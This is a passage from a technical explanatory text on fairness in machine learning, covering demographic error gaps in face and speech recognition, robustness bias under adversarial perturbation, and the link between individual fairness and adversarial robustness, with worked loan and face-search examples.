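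The 2018 figures are for guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from finding their photograph in a database, but people still cite them as if they described current face recognition. Current matching software also has large gaps in error rates between groups. According to Federation of American Scientists figures cited by CaraComp, the best system in March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups differ in age and sex as well as region, and such a large ratio can arise when the lower rate is close to zero.

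Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35 of every 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The companies have since replaced those systems.

Whisper, a more recent speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes invents whole phrases. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. This gap is much smaller than the racial gap in the older systems, but an invented sentence in a medical record could do more harm than a misheard word.

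### Whether scarce training data is the cause

The usual explanation for these gaps is underrepresentation. A model trained mostly on white faces learns which features tell white people apart, but may learn less about those that tell Black people apart, and so give photos of two different Black people too high a similarity score.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to find diseases in chest X-rays and varied only the proportion of men and women in the training data. The models performed worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the images, the models performed worse on it than when they were trained on an equal split.

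Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face-matching algorithms for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Many produced far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but some algorithms from Asian developers did not. Those developers probably had more Asian faces to train on. This comparison is weaker evidence than the X-ray experiment because the algorithms also differed in other ways.

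Balancing the training data does not always close the accuracy gap between groups. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained face recognition models on seven different mixes of men and women. The models trained on equal numbers of each were still not equally accurate for both. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, but those models were not the most accurate for either sex. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a group was underrepresented in the training data, although underrepresentation can cause them.

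The National Physical Laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data, so its test cannot settle the question for the police system. The test does help assess some other explanations. One is that people from a group with more photographs in the database have more chances of being falsely matched. This may well matter in the real police database, but it cannot explain the gap between ethnic groups in the test, because each group had about the same number of photographs.

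Image quality is another possible cause, since the software would make more mistakes about a group if police had worse pictures of it. The volunteers were all photographed with the same types of camera in similar conditions, which rules out most of this effect. A camera can still record less detail in darker skin under the same light, but skin tone alone is a poor explanation because, at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A general scarcity of Black faces would not explain that difference either, although a scarcity of Black women's faces might.

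The threshold determines how many errors result from a difference in scores between groups, but it does not create that difference. It is the easiest cause of unequal error rates to test because changing it requires no new data, and the police chiefs' brief change in 2024 showed that it has a large effect in practice.

Unequal error rates sometimes come from the labels used to train a model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software gave Black patients lower risk scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected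 for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Adding more Black patients to the training data with the same labels would not have removed the bias.

Finally, some inputs may be harder to classify. Recordings of people with aphasia contain longer pauses, and Whisper was more likely to invent text when there was more silence. Koenecke and colleagues compared how the older speech systems handled identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The racial gap was just as large, so differences in vocabulary or grammar were not the main problem. The systems were worse at recognizing the sounds of Black speakers' English, which may well be because their training data contained too little of it.

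## Unequal vulnerability: when one group is easier to attack

The National Physical Laboratory and *Gender Shades* measured errors on photographs that nobody had altered to fool the software. A model can have equal error rates across groups on such photographs and still be easier to fool on inputs from one group, because those inputs lie closer to its decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues call this robustness bias, and their definition applies to any division of the data, including output classes as well as groups of people.

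### Measuring the gap

Let d(x) be the distance from an input x to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. For a group P and a distance τ, Nanda and colleagues calculate

Î(P, τ) = (inputs in P that the model gets right and that have d(x) > τ) ÷ (all inputs in P)

At τ = 0, Î(P, τ) is the group's accuracy. When τ equals the perturbation budget ε, it is the share of the group that the model still classifies correctly under the worst attack within that budget, and 1 − Î(P, ε) is the group's robust error.

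Their measure of the gap at a given distance, RB, leaves out the inputs that the model already gets wrong:

RB(P, τ) = | share of correctly classified inputs in P with d(x) > τ − the same share outside P |

In the loan example, an attacker can reverse 50 of the 800 correct decisions about group A and 40 of the 160 about group B. That leaves 93.75% of the correct decisions safe in group A and 75% in group B, so RB is 18.75 percentage points.

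RB depends on τ, and a developer may not know what budget an attacker will have. Nanda and colleagues therefore also compare the areas under the whole curves:

σ(P) = (area under Î for P − area under Î for the other groups) ÷ (area under Î for the other groups)

A negative σ means that P is less robust than the rest. The published formula adds up the other groups' curves, but a figure caption describes the same expression as their mean. The mean is the sensible reading, because with more than two groups a sum would make almost every group look less robust.

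The area is the group's average distance from the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For example, a correctly classified input at distance 0.3 counts towards Î at every τ below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3. As a result, σ mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, and the correctly classified inputs lie 0.5 from the boundary on average in both groups. The areas are 0.45 and 0.30, and σ for women is −0.33, even though RB could be zero at every τ.

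Nanda and colleagues illustrate robustness bias with two classifiers that separate blue points from green ones. Colour is the class and shape is the group, and each colour includes both round points and crosses. Both classifiers label every point correctly, but their boundaries are in different places. With the same budget, an attacker can flip 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses on the first classifier, and 30% of each shape on the second. RB is 40 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Accuracy parity, equal opportunity and any other measure based only on the labels would give both classifiers the same score.

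In this example, the classifier without robustness bias is also safer overall and no less accurate. But a classifier that exposed 70% of both shapes would have an RB of zero too, because it would have closed the gap by making the safer shape as vulnerable as the other. An audit should therefore report each group's robust error as well as the gap.

### Estimating the distance

Anyone who has the weights of a linear classifier with two possible answers can calculate d(x) exactly. The loan applicant who scored 626 is six points above the threshold, and the weights are 40 and −30. The ℓ2 distance is 6 ÷ √(40² + 30²) = 0.12, and the ℓ∞ distance is 6 ÷ (40 + 30) = 0.086, so a budget of 0.1 reversed the decision under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2.

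A neural network has no such formula for the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but an attack gives an upper bound. Nanda and colleagues used two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.3, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, though a better attack might find a closer point. An attack that worked badly on one group would therefore make that group look safer than it is.

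Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter an answer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s and a share p of the copies get the winning answer, no ℓ2 change smaller than s × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter that answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25 and p = 90%, the safe distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In practice p is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, whose boundary may differ from the original's.

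Nanda and colleagues checked these methods against exact distances for a linear model. They counted how often each method gave σ the right sign across 151 classes and groups from five sets of images and labels.

| Method | Bound on the distance | Same sign as the exact σ | Average difference in σ | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Upper | 125 of 151 (83%) | 0.17 | 0.07 |
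| Carlini–Wagner | Upper | 125 of 151 (83%) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Randomized smoothing | Lower, for the smoothed model | 101 of 151 (67%) | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Smoothing did only modestly better than chance, since guessing would get about half the signs right. Its average difference from the exact values looks small because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The comparison is also mostly about classes. Of the 151 entries, 130 come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 13 are based on age bands in two face datasets, and only eight are based on sex or ethnicity.

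The two attacks agreed on the sign in 708 of 755 cases on five neural networks, where the exact distance is unknown. They are consistent, but two similar attacks could easily miss the same parts of a boundary. Smoothing agreed with the attacks at least 75% of the time on the face datasets but only a little over half the time on CIFAR-100. A claim that one group is less robust is therefore much stronger when all three methods support it.

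### Faces in UTKFace

The most relevant results come from UTKFace, a set of about 24,000 photographs labeled by age, sex and ethnicity. Nanda and colleagues trained six networks to sort the faces into five age bands. The age bands are the classes, and sex and ethnicity define the groups.

Every model was less robust for Black people than for others, and more robust for Asian people. The models were also always less robust for faces aged 40 to 60 and more robust for those under 15, while results for the 15–25 and over-60 bands varied from model to model. Even where the sign of σ was stable, its size differed a good deal between models. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model.

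This is good evidence that the gaps exist in these models, but not that skin colour or ethnicity causes them. The comparison did not match ethnic groups by age. Photographs of children were easy to classify robustly, so a group with many of them would look robust for that reason alone.

Another problem is that the UTKFace models were only 66% to 71% accurate, as Dooley (2023) reports in *Expanding Robustness in Responsible AI for Novel Bias Mitigation*. Since σ counts every mistake as a distance of zero, roughly three in ten photographs add nothing to the area under the curve. Some of the gap in σ may therefore just be a difference in accuracy between groups.

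Much of the pattern appeared early in training. After one pass through the training data, σ under DeepFool already had its final sign in 637 of 755 cases. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Nanda and colleagues argue that this introduced biases. They cite a network trained only on UTKFace, which showed almost no robustness bias after its first pass. But that network was still close to guessing, so it was unlikely to show any. Comparing the finished models would better test whether companies that build on public models inherit their weak spots.

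These networks all had ordinary training. Adversarial training moves the boundary and can create gaps of its own.

### Commercial face detectors under noise

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested commercial face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for unequal robustness, using natural noise rather than attacks. A face detector locates faces in a picture, which is usually necessary before a recognition system can identify anyone.

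They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and altered each one in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and random speckles, at five strengths. They counted an error if a detector found a different number of faces in the altered photograph than in the original. This table shows average error rates across the three companies.

| Comparison | Dataset | Group with more errors | Group with fewer errors |
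|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type | Casual Conversations | Darker, 9.7% | Lighter, 8.5% |
| Lighting | Casual Conversations | Dim, 12.5% | Bright, 7.8% |
| Gender presentation | Casual Conversations | Masculine, 9.6% | Feminine, 8.9% |
| Gender presentation | Adience | Masculine, 19.8% | Feminine, 18.8% |
| Gender presentation | MIAP | Masculine, 15.4% | Feminine, 13.7% |

On UTKFace, the error rate was about 9% for both sexes. Older people had more errors in every dataset. In Adience, for example, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

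Error rates on the original photographs were far below 1%, so an audit that used only clean images would have found almost no errors to compare. The direction of the gap between the sexes is also surprising, because women fared worse in *Gender Shades*. The tasks are different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the group with the higher error rate on clean images will also be less robust to attack.

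Lighting affected errors more than skin type did, and it also changed the gap between skin types. The odds of an error were 9% higher for people with darker skin in bright light, but only 3% higher in dim light. A relative gap can therefore shrink just because conditions get worse for everyone.

The error count treats the detector's answer on the clean photograph as correct, even though it may be wrong. The researchers marked the faces in 772 photographs by hand and found that the error count correlated strongly (0.91) with a standard measure of accuracy.

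*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors and used that kind of standard measure throughout. It again found more errors for people who were older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) looked at age and gender presentation, and found that no commercial detector had smaller gaps between groups than every academic one.

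None of this shows that the companies' products are easier to attack for some groups, because noise isn't designed to fool a model as an attack is. For a linear classifier with n input values, random noise usually has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to push an input equally far towards the boundary. With 100,000 input values, that is about 316 times as long.

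For a linear classifier, the group closer to the boundary would be more vulnerable to both noise and attack. A neural network's boundary is curved, so random noise may cross a different part of it than an attacker would find. The audits make unequal vulnerability to attack more plausible in commercial detectors, but researchers would have to attack the detectors to test this. The audits date from 2021 and 2022, and the products may have changed since.

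### Recent evidence from attacks

In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) experimentally attacked systems that search for photographs from a written description. They mostly tested versions of CLIP, a public model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The system returns the photographs whose numbers best match the description's.

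The attacker adds one altered photograph to the collection. When someone searches for a picture of a dark-skinned person, the attacker takes the best-matching picture of a light-skinned person and perturbs it to match the description even better. For a search about a light-skinned person, the attacker does the reverse. The attack succeeds if the altered photograph comes first in the results. Lazzaro and colleagues call this poisoning because the attacker adds to the database, but the model is already trained and does not change. The attack is meant to widen gaps between groups, but the results also show whose searches are easier to attack.

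With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on a standard version of CLIP, at almost equal rates for the two groups. The gap appeared only when Lazzaro and colleagues used a far smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.05. The table shows the results for a database with equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. The group rates are calculated from the overall rate and the gap, since each group accounted for half the searches.

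| Model, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | Overall success | Gap | Searches about dark-skinned people | Searches about light-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer version | 54.4% | 16.7 points | about 63% | about 46% |
| CLIP, convolutional version | 53.8% | 18.3 points | about 63% | about 45% |
| CLIP-DEB, altered to reduce racial bias | 55.5% | 16.3 points | about 64% | about 47% |
| FairCLIP, altered to reduce racial bias | 66.0% | 12.4 points | about 72% | about 60% |

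FairCLIP had the smallest gap but left both groups easier to attack than standard CLIP did, a case of levelling down. The gap between the sexes was under one point for the transformer version of CLIP.

The racial gap was 15.1 points when dark-skinned people made up 30% of the photographs in the database and 18.3 points when they made up 70%. A shortage of dark-skinned people in the database is therefore not the main cause of the gap, though a shortage in CLIP's training data still could be.

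Part of the gap may come from ordinary errors. Before any attack, the transformer version of CLIP ranked the right photograph first about 10 percentage points less often in searches about dark-skinned people. If the right photograph is already a poor match, an altered one can more easily rank above it.

The smaller budget is also unrealistically small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 allows a change of one brightness step in only about 160 of the more than 100,000 values in an ordinary image file. Saving the file would probably round away much of a perturbation spread more finely. The experiment shows that the model is more sensitive for one group, but an attacker with a practical budget could hijack almost any search on CLIP.

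This pattern should be common, because an attacker with no budget cannot fool the model about anyone and one with a large enough budget can fool it about everyone. The gap between groups can be large only at intermediate budgets. Equal success rates under a single strong attack therefore do not rule out robustness bias, which is a good reason to report RB at several values of τ.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, studied groups defined by both age and sex. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. It gives no label and has no decision boundary, so they measured how much an attack changed the rebuilt image. They trained the models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and attacked 60 photographs from each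 of four groups.

Older women were the least robust group in the standard model and the smallest group in the data, which fits the idea that scarce training data makes a group easier to attack. However, women as a whole were less robust than men, even though the data contained more photographs of women. Poor performance on unaltered images did not explain the results either. The model rebuilt some photographs of older people well but changed them greatly under attack, while some that it rebuilt badly, mostly of young people, changed much less.

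Attacks often pushed the rebuilt pictures of older women towards another group, so a separate classifier misjudged their age or sex. A setting that made the model more robust for all four groups also made many rebuilt faces look more like the majority. A smaller measured gap between groups could therefore hide a new kind of error.

The samples were small. The perturbations were visible because weaker ones did too little damage to allow a comparison. The study is evidence that groups can differ in their vulnerability to deliberate attack, but it does not show that they do when the attack is imperceptible.

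*FIDA* (2026) studies backdoor attacks with triggers such as glasses or a lip colour, and reports some variation in attack success across the five ethnic categories in UTKFace. These triggers raise a fairness problem that ordinary perturbations do not, because people who naturally wear or resemble a trigger could set it off by accident. *FIDA* did not measure how often that happens.

### Evasion and impersonation

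Nanda and colleagues treat being close to the boundary as a disadvantage, which it is for a reliable applicant whose loan an attacker wants to block. But robustness bias against a group helps members who want to avoid face recognition by adding perturbations to their own photographs before posting them. If their faces lie close to the boundary, a smaller, less visible change is enough. If these perturbation tools worked less well for some groups, a question that *FairDeFace* (2025) takes up, those groups would have less privacy.

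The answer changes again if an attacker impersonates someone by altering a photograph of their own face until the system matches it to the victim. Even a very robust photograph of the victim offers no protection, because the attacker doesn't alter it. The difficulty of the attack depends on the distance from the attacker's photograph to the nearest image that the system would identify as the victim.

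The hypothetical face search system from the discussion of thresholds shows how much these two kinds of vulnerability can differ. Correct matches score an average of 0.92 in both groups, while the closest stranger scores an average of 0.60 in group A and 0.68 in group B.

| Threshold | Fall in score needed to evade a correct match, both groups | Rise needed to match the closest stranger, group A | Rise needed, group B |
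|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

If a perturbation of a given size moves scores equally in both groups, evasion is equally easy for both. But at a threshold of 0.84, an impersonator in group B needs a change only two thirds as large as an impersonator in group A does. If impersonators resemble people from their own group, the likely victims are also in group B. Testing only evasion would reveal no robustness bias in this system. Raising the threshold to 0.88 makes impersonation harder for both groups but evasion easier.

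The same thing could happen with the real police search software. When the National Physical Laboratory tested it at a threshold of 0.80, it wrongly matched Black women far more often than white women, so Black women's scores against strangers were already closer to the threshold. This suggests that Black women would be easier to impersonate, but the laboratory did not test any attacks, and perturbations may not move scores equally for every group.

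Loans raise a similar problem. The 40 reversible decisions about group B could be approvals that an attacker could turn into refusals, or correct refusals that the applicants themselves could turn into approvals. RB is the same in both cases, but the applicants lose in the first and the lender loses in the second. An auditor could distinguish them by measuring the distance separately for each direction of error, and by stating who controls the input and who gains from the mistake.

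### Comparing budgets across skin tones and lighting

Comparisons between groups also assume that a pixel change of a given size is equivalent for everyone, but it may not be equally visible on dark and light skin. If an attacker raises the pixel value of a dark skin patch from 40 to 48 and that of a light skin patch from 200 to 208, a standard screen emits about 39% more light from the dark patch and 9% more from the light one.

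The visible difference is much smaller than this suggests, because image formats account for how people perceive brightness. On the CIE lightness scale, which approximates human perception and runs from 0 to 100, the change is about 3.8 points for the dark patch and 2.9 for the light one. By this calculation, a perturbation with the same budget is somewhat easier to see on darker skin. An attacker who had to stay unnoticed might need a smaller budget there, and a test with equal budgets would then overstate the danger to people with darker skin. Skin texture, the screen and the room could all change the result. Redgrave and Czajka's participants judged pictures of birds, so their results do not show whether perturbations are easier to see on darker skin.

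A norm may also be misleading about the model. Suppose a model ignores overall brightness, so that halving every pixel value never changes its answer. If a perturbation δ fools it about a bright photograph, then ½δ must fool it about the dimmed copy. In symbols,

d(½x) = ½ d(x)

The dim photograph is exactly half as far from the boundary, even though the model treats both versions identically. A group whose photographs are more often dimly lit, or whose faces a camera recorded with less contrast, would therefore show robustness bias under a fixed budget.

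A researcher could correct for this by dividing each distance by the photograph's contrast, which would help show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the camera. But the uncorrected gap still matters to the people in the photographs if an attacker can make the same pixel changes to every file, so it makes sense to report the gap with and without the correction.

Distances from different datasets are even harder to compare. In Nanda and colleagues' linear models, the median distance was 0.38 for Adience and 0.12 for UTKFace. According to Dooley, they divided Adience's pixel values by about 0.225 before training but did not rescale UTKFace's. If they measured distances after this step, the division would have made every Adience distance more than four times as large, so the Adience photographs may be no harder to attack than the UTKFace ones.

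A pixel budget is the wrong limit for physical attacks. For an attack using printed glasses, a more useful test compares how often the same glasses fool the camera when people from each group wear them, in the light where the camera will operate.

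## Individual fairness as a form of robustness

The choice of distance also matters for individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly and does not compare groups. Its formula is nearly the same as the one for robustness to attack, so a method built for one can often be used for the other.

### Two formulas

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed the standard definition of individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of a loan. For any two people x and x′, the difference in their treatment, D(M(x), M(x′)), must not exceed d(x, x′), which measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Later work often multiplies d by a constant K.

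| | Requirement | Distance between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′) | How much two people differ for the task |
| Adversarial robustness | f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | How much the input numbers differ |

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) writes robustness and individual fairness as the same rule, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within δ. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz version of individual fairness is equivalent to a rule of this kind, in which, for every ρ, changing an input by up to ρ changes the output by at most K·ρ. In this form, robustness and individual fairness differ only in the distance they use.

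Researchers usually test robustness around particular inputs, such as the photographs in a test set, whereas individual fairness covers every possible pair of people. No useful yes-or-no classifier can fully satisfy individual fairness if applicants can be arbitrarily similar, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cut-off get opposite answers. The Lipschitz condition therefore suits scores and probabilities better than final decisions.

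### A loan score that is robust but unfair

Suppose a lender uses two numbers between 0 and 1, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5:

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × neighbourhood

Suppose also that neighbourhood says nothing about repayment once income is known, but closely tracks ethnicity.

| Applicant | Income | Neighbourhood | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approve |
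| Both numbers fall by 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Approve |
| Only neighbourhood changes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | Refuse |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, no attacker can get this applicant refused, but the lender would refuse someone with the same income from a different neighbourhood. If only income should count, the distance between these two people is zero and their scores should be equal. Their scores differ by 0.20, so no value of K satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because K × 0 is 0. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the same score meets the condition everywhere with K = 1, since its weights add up to 1.

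A model can also be fair in this sense and still be easy to attack. If the lender used income alone with the same cut-off, neighbourhood would make no difference, but an attacker could get an applicant with an income of 0.55 refused by lowering that figure by 0.1. The usual robustness test allows small changes to every input, while a fairness test allows any change to some inputs, such as neighbourhood, and almost no change to the rest.

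### Attacking along directions that should not matter

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this link into SenSR, a form of adversarial training that uses a different distance. The developer first chooses sensitive directions, which are changes to the input that should not affect the answer. A direction can combine several features, so it can include proxies for a sensitive attribute such as sex. For a model that predicted income from census records, Yurochkin and colleagues fitted a simple model to predict people's sex from their other features. They used the direction from that model, along with the entries for sex and race, as the sensitive directions.

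The fair distance d leaves out any movement along these directions. For each training example x with correct label y, the attack looks for the input x′ that maximizes

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · d(x, x′)²

where L is the loss and λ is a price on distance. Movement along a sensitive direction is free. SenSR raises λ when the attacked inputs have moved too far on average, and lowers it when they have some of the budget left. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs, as in ordinary adversarial training. For the loan score, the attack would set a reliable applicant's neighbourhood to 0. The applicant would still repay, so the refusal raises the loss, and training shifts weight away from neighbourhood.

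SenSR could help when a group is underrepresented. Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that lie side by side, one much smaller than the other. Ordinary training tilts the decision boundary to suit the larger group. An attack that moves points from one group's side to the other exposes the tilt, and SenSR removes it.

They tested SenSR on a model that labels words as positive or negative. People's names should not affect the result, but the ordinary model gave names typical of white Americans much more positive scores than names typical of Black Americans. The name gap in this table is the difference in scores between the two groups' names, while accuracy is measured on the positive and negative words. The last column compares the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", which were not used in training.

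| Training | Accuracy | Gap between white and Black names | Gap between the food sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 4.10 |
| Robust, with ordinary straight-line distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.33 |
| SenSR, directions from a list of baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Robust training with the ordinary distance cut the name gap by almost half, and changing the distance removed nearly all of the rest. The baby names came from New York records, and the method required no data on anyone's ethnicity. Using the test names instead gave the smallest name gap but worked less well on the food sentences, probably because the directions were too specific.

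This is an easy case, since few people would argue that a name should carry a sentiment, but the census model was harder. SenSR raised the share of people whose prediction stayed the same when "husband" became "wife" from 84.8% to 93.4%, but accuracy, averaged over the two income classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. SenSR also reduced a summary measure of the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.179 to 0.068. A competing method designed to close group gaps reduced this measure to 0.082, but only 80.7% of its predictions stayed the same when "husband" became "wife", fewer than with ordinary training.

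### Certifying individual fairness

An attack can find unfair treatment but cannot prove that there is none. SenSR offers a partial certificate, the difference between the model's average loss before and after the attack. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a small difference will stay small for new people from the same population. Because the difference is an average, it could be small even if the model treats a few people very unfairly. With a neural network, the attack may also miss the worst case.

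Other methods check every person in a defined set. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), defines such a set for each person. It contains everyone who differs from that person by at most a small amount on the non-sensitive features, whatever their sensitive features are. The method then calculates the range of outputs the model could give across the set, using interval bound propagation, a technique from research on verifying neural networks, including their robustness.

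In the loan example, the set might include incomes from 0.65 to 0.75 and every possible neighbourhood. The lowest score is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 and the highest is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85. The range crosses the cut-off, so some similar people get different decisions. If the lender changed the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the range would be 0.585 to 0.775, and everyone in the set would get a loan.

A neural network needs this calculation at every layer. The resulting range is often too wide, because it combines extreme values that no single input could produce together. The method may therefore fail to certify a fair model, but it will not certify an unfair one. Ma and colleagues use the ranges to repair finished models. They first train the earlier layers to narrow the ranges, then solve for a change to the last layer that guarantees the same decision throughout each set. Across whole datasets, their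 repairs improved fairness by a relative average of 95.9%, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method. The guarantee covers only the people used in the repair and those similar to them.

Randomized smoothing can guarantee individual fairness for everyone. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) uses it to report the share of an applicant's noisy copies that the model accepts, not just the most common answer. The method adds more noise to features that should matter less. With the right amounts of noise, no two people's acceptance probabilities differ by more than the distance between them under the chosen fairness metric, whatever the original model was.

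However, the guarantee no longer holds once the lender uses a cut-off to turn these probabilities into decisions. Probabilities of 51% and 49% for two similar applicants easily satisfy it, but a 50% cut-off approves one and rejects the other. The lender could preserve the guarantee by deciding each application at random, using the applicant's probability, as Dwork and colleagues' definition assumes, but many applicants would probably find that hard to accept.

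In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) aim to guarantee fair final decisions for all possible inputs. They start with an untrained model proved fair by a verification program, then randomly alter the sensitive attribute during training so that the model does not learn to depend on it. On a dataset for predicting reoffending, the share of people whose prediction stayed the same when their recorded race changed rose from 90.1% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. On census data, the same guarantee for sex reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The proof relies on small training steps and on their expected effect, so testing the finished model still makes sense.

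A more serious limit is that a certificate of individual fairness is only as good as the distance used to define similarity. Zhang and Sun count two people as similar only if they differ only in the sensitive attribute. The loan score would pass this test perfectly because it never receives the applicant's ethnicity, even though neighbourhood conveys much of the same information.

### Who sets the distance

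Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organization to propose it. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and said that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Fifteen years later, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the lack of a distance as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide use.

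They propose to learn the distance from experts' answers to questions such as "is this X-ray more similar to that one or to the other?", which are easier to answer than a request to rate similarity with a number. The method allows for mistakes, and with enough data it recovers the distance behind the answers, provided that distance has the mathematical form they assume. Random mistakes average out, but a prejudice that the experts share would become part of the learned distance.

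Yeom and Fredrikson suggest working backwards. Given a finished model, they look for the smallest distance under which it is individually fair, and let people judge whether that distance is reasonable. For a linear score, the weights provide the answer. The loan score's own distance is

0.6 × (difference in income) + 0.4 × (difference in neighbourhood)

A regulator could then ask the lender why neighbourhood should count two thirds as much as income. That question is much easier to discuss than which distance is right in general, although few neural networks can be summarised so simply.

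Even after agreeing on a distance, people must still choose a radius within which two individuals count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) points out that most work focuses on the distance and leaves this radius poorly specified. The data may also misrepresent people. In the American health software that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, a distance based on cost would have counted a Black patient as similar to a healthier white one. Giving both the same risk score would have satisfied individual fairness without removing the bias.

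Adversarial robustness also depends on a debatable measure of distance between inputs, as the studies of what people notice in photographs showed. But researchers can at least test whether people see a change, while no experiment can settle whether two applicants deserve the same treatment.

### Similar treatment and unequal group rates

Treating similar people alike does not guarantee equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Dwork and colleagues give a counterexample about loan advertisements, illustrated here with 1,000 people, 100 in group S and 900 in group T. The agreed distance between people is based on credit scores and divides them into two very different clusters. Within each cluster, people are practically identical for the purpose of the advertisements.

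| | Lower credit cluster | Higher credit cluster | Share shown the better loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Group T | 90 | 810 | 90% |

The lender shows the better loan to everyone in the higher cluster and the worse one to everyone else. It treats similar people identically, so individual fairness holds, but the demographic parity difference is 80 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that the largest such gap possible is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. To match the other group, 80% of group S would have to move from the lower cluster to the higher one, so if the clusters are a distance of 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.8. Individual fairness guarantees nearly equal rates only when the groups are close together under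 the chosen distance.

The lender cannot close this gap while still treating everyone in a cluster alike, unless it ignores credit altogether. If people in the lower cluster see the better loan with probability p and those in the higher cluster with probability q, equal group rates require

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

which is true only when p = q. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest relaxing the rule between groups but keeping it within each one. They also consider changing the distance, so that the strongest members of group S count as similar to the strongest members of group T. This may be justified if the credit scores reflect unequal opportunities, but it reopens the question of who decides.

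A lender hostile to group S could also exploit this gap by replacing the worse loan advertisement with an insulting one. The swap would drive away 90% of group S and only 10% of group T without treating similar people differently.

Demographic parity can still be described as a kind of stability, as Taturyan and colleagues show, but the change is to the population and not to any one person's data. If group S makes up a share π of the audience, the overall share of people who see the better loan is

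0.9 − 0.8π

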